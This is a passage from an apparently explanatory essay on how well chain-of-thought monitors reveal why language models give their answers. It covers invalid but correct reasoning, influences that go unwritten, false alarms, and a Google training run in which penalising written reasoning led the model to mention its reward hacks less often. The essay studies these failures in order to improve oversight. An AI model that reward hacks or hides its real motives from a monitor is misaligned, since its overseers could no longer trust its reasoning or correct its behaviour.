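A step can be useful without changing the answer, such as checking a sum and finding it correct. The method also tracks only the right answer, so it provides less evidence about models that settle early on a wrong one. Reasons written after reaching an answer can still be good reasons. A doctor who recognises migraine at a glance may then list the symptoms that support the diagnosis, and a colleague can check that list.

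The timing therefore matters to a monitor trying to find out why the model gave its answer, but not to someone grading whether a text supports its conclusion. The written steps may have had little to do with the answer, and if so, neither scoring them one at a time nor reading them as a whole would show the monitor why the model gave it.

### Right answers from invalid steps

Written steps can also fail to justify a right answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. The models answered 58.0% of the hardest problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid solution.

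More than half of these invalid solutions passed every check of format and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In one of the paper's problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the model should add the glands to the other organs. If it adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, the sum is still right because both are 21.

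A grader that checked only the sum would pass this step. The researchers' program rejects the step because it tracks where each number came from, like the graders that record which premises a step relies on. This is good evidence that checking steps in isolation can overvalue a solution, and that recording the connections can fix this when someone knows them all beforehand, though few real tasks come with such a record.

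Some of the right answers were lucky, since answers run only from 0 to 22 and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. But luck doesn't explain the results after the researchers scrambled part of the text in the training solutions. With the lightest scrambling, the trained model got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, about as many as the model trained on clean solutions, although none of its own solutions passed the checks. The text evidently helped the model calculate even though it wasn't a valid argument.

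The models had 124 million parameters and were trained only on such problems, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The researchers also point out that an invalid written solution doesn't rule out sound reasoning inside the model.

### Influences that stay unwritten

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitoring works when a model can't reach its answer without writing out its reasoning. In the thyroid diagnosis task, the model received up to 22 facts about a patient and had to choose among 10 conditions. The paper counts the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without one.

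To find out which facts mattered, they removed one at a time and sampled many new chains of thought. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. At least a fifth of the right answers in the first condition must then have depended on that fact, since the model would have lost them without it. In general, if $p_1$ is the success rate with the fact and $p_0$ the rate without it, the share is at least

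$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which Qwen3-8B needed its chain of thought, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. A judge model read the chains of thought and almost never found that they used either fact. On another set of medical cases, Qwen3-8B also mentioned the influence of age and sex far less often than it should have.

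Bürger and colleagues tested whether the fact influenced the answer only at the end, bypassing the written reasoning. They took chains of thought written without the fact, stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer, and added the fact. This had only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning as the model wrote it, although the text hardly ever mentioned that influence.

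We would expect roughly this result if a fact changed how the model interpreted the other findings. For example, a hormone level might suggest one condition in a woman and another in a man, and the model could apply the difference without stating it. But the result could also occur if the fact made one diagnosis slightly more likely by the same amount for every patient, so it doesn't prove configural reasoning. In both cases, graders can't score the consideration because it isn't in the text.

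Bürger and colleagues found such failures in four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. They suspect that monitoring will work better when the monitored behavior requires a long stretch of reasoning devoted to it. If so, a monitor is more likely to spot an elaborate plan to sabotage a program than a slight bias in how a model weighs evidence.

### False alarms on sound judgments

A monitor that checks whether every conclusion follows from written steps may flag a good but brief judgment as suspicious. It could flag the first asthma note, for example, because the doctor never explained why the normal reading was dangerous.

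Even if brief answers are uncommon, they could account for most of the alarms. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 answers, of which 10 involve misconduct, and catches nine of those. Among the other 990, it flags 2% of the 890 that spell out their reasons and 30% of the 100 that don't. Of its roughly 57 alarms, 30 are for sound but brief answers. People who review the alarms might soon start to ignore them, or they might train the model to explain everything.

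Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The physics study comes closest, but under its rules, monitors were not to count a missing justification as an error. A developer looking for errors can adopt the same rule, but it is harder to adopt when looking for bad intent, because a model that leaves out its real motive also gives too few reasons for its answer.

In the test with false answer keys, monitors that believed a sound solution had the wrong answer usually found a step to blame. A monitor that disagrees with an expert's unusual but correct conclusion might do the same, and blaming a specific step would make its objection seem better founded than it is. This is an extrapolation, since the monitors in the test were given an answer key and hadn't formed their own view.

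The problem may grow as models write down less of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models, and that OpenAI found it substantially harder to monitor. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

When a chain of thought leaves out a reason, a monitor could get a second opinion, check the result, or look at the model's record on similar cases instead of treating the gap as evidence of misconduct. These checks take more work than reading the text, but they don't depend on whether the model can explain its reasoning.

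### Pressure to write the expected reasons

The other risk comes from training a model on the monitor's findings. The model can then improve its score by changing what it writes without changing how it reaches its answers.

Part of this happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut the developer didn't intend, such as special code that makes a test pass.

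Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline. However, this was one small run and not part of any model Google released. The monitor still had some use, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

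Google's model learned to leave out reasons that drove its behaviour, but a model rewarded for itemised reasons could learn to add reasons that didn't. Suppose a model recognises a disease from a combination of symptoms but earns points for each finding it links to the diagnosis. It could make the same diagnosis and then list a link for each finding. The list might be true and even useful to the patient, but a monitor would learn little from it about how the model reached the diagnosis.

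Google's run doesn't test this directly, but the other experiments make it plausible. Li and colleagues found many steps whose wording had almost no effect on the answer, so a model could rewrite them to suit a grader without losing much accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on solutions with unnecessary steps also wrote unnecessary steps. The models copied the form of the reasoning they were trained on, so a neatly itemised chain of thought may reflect only what earlier graders rewarded. On tasks where putting thoughts into words lowers accuracy, requiring itemised reasoning could also lead to more wrong answers.

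Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who wants itemised reasons can ask for them in the final answer and leave the chain of thought out of the grading. The explanation may still differ from what drove the answer, but a monitor could compare it with reasoning that the developer hadn't directly trained to look good. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers test how faithfully a model's reasoning reflects its computation before and after this kind of training, which would help show whether the separation had worked.
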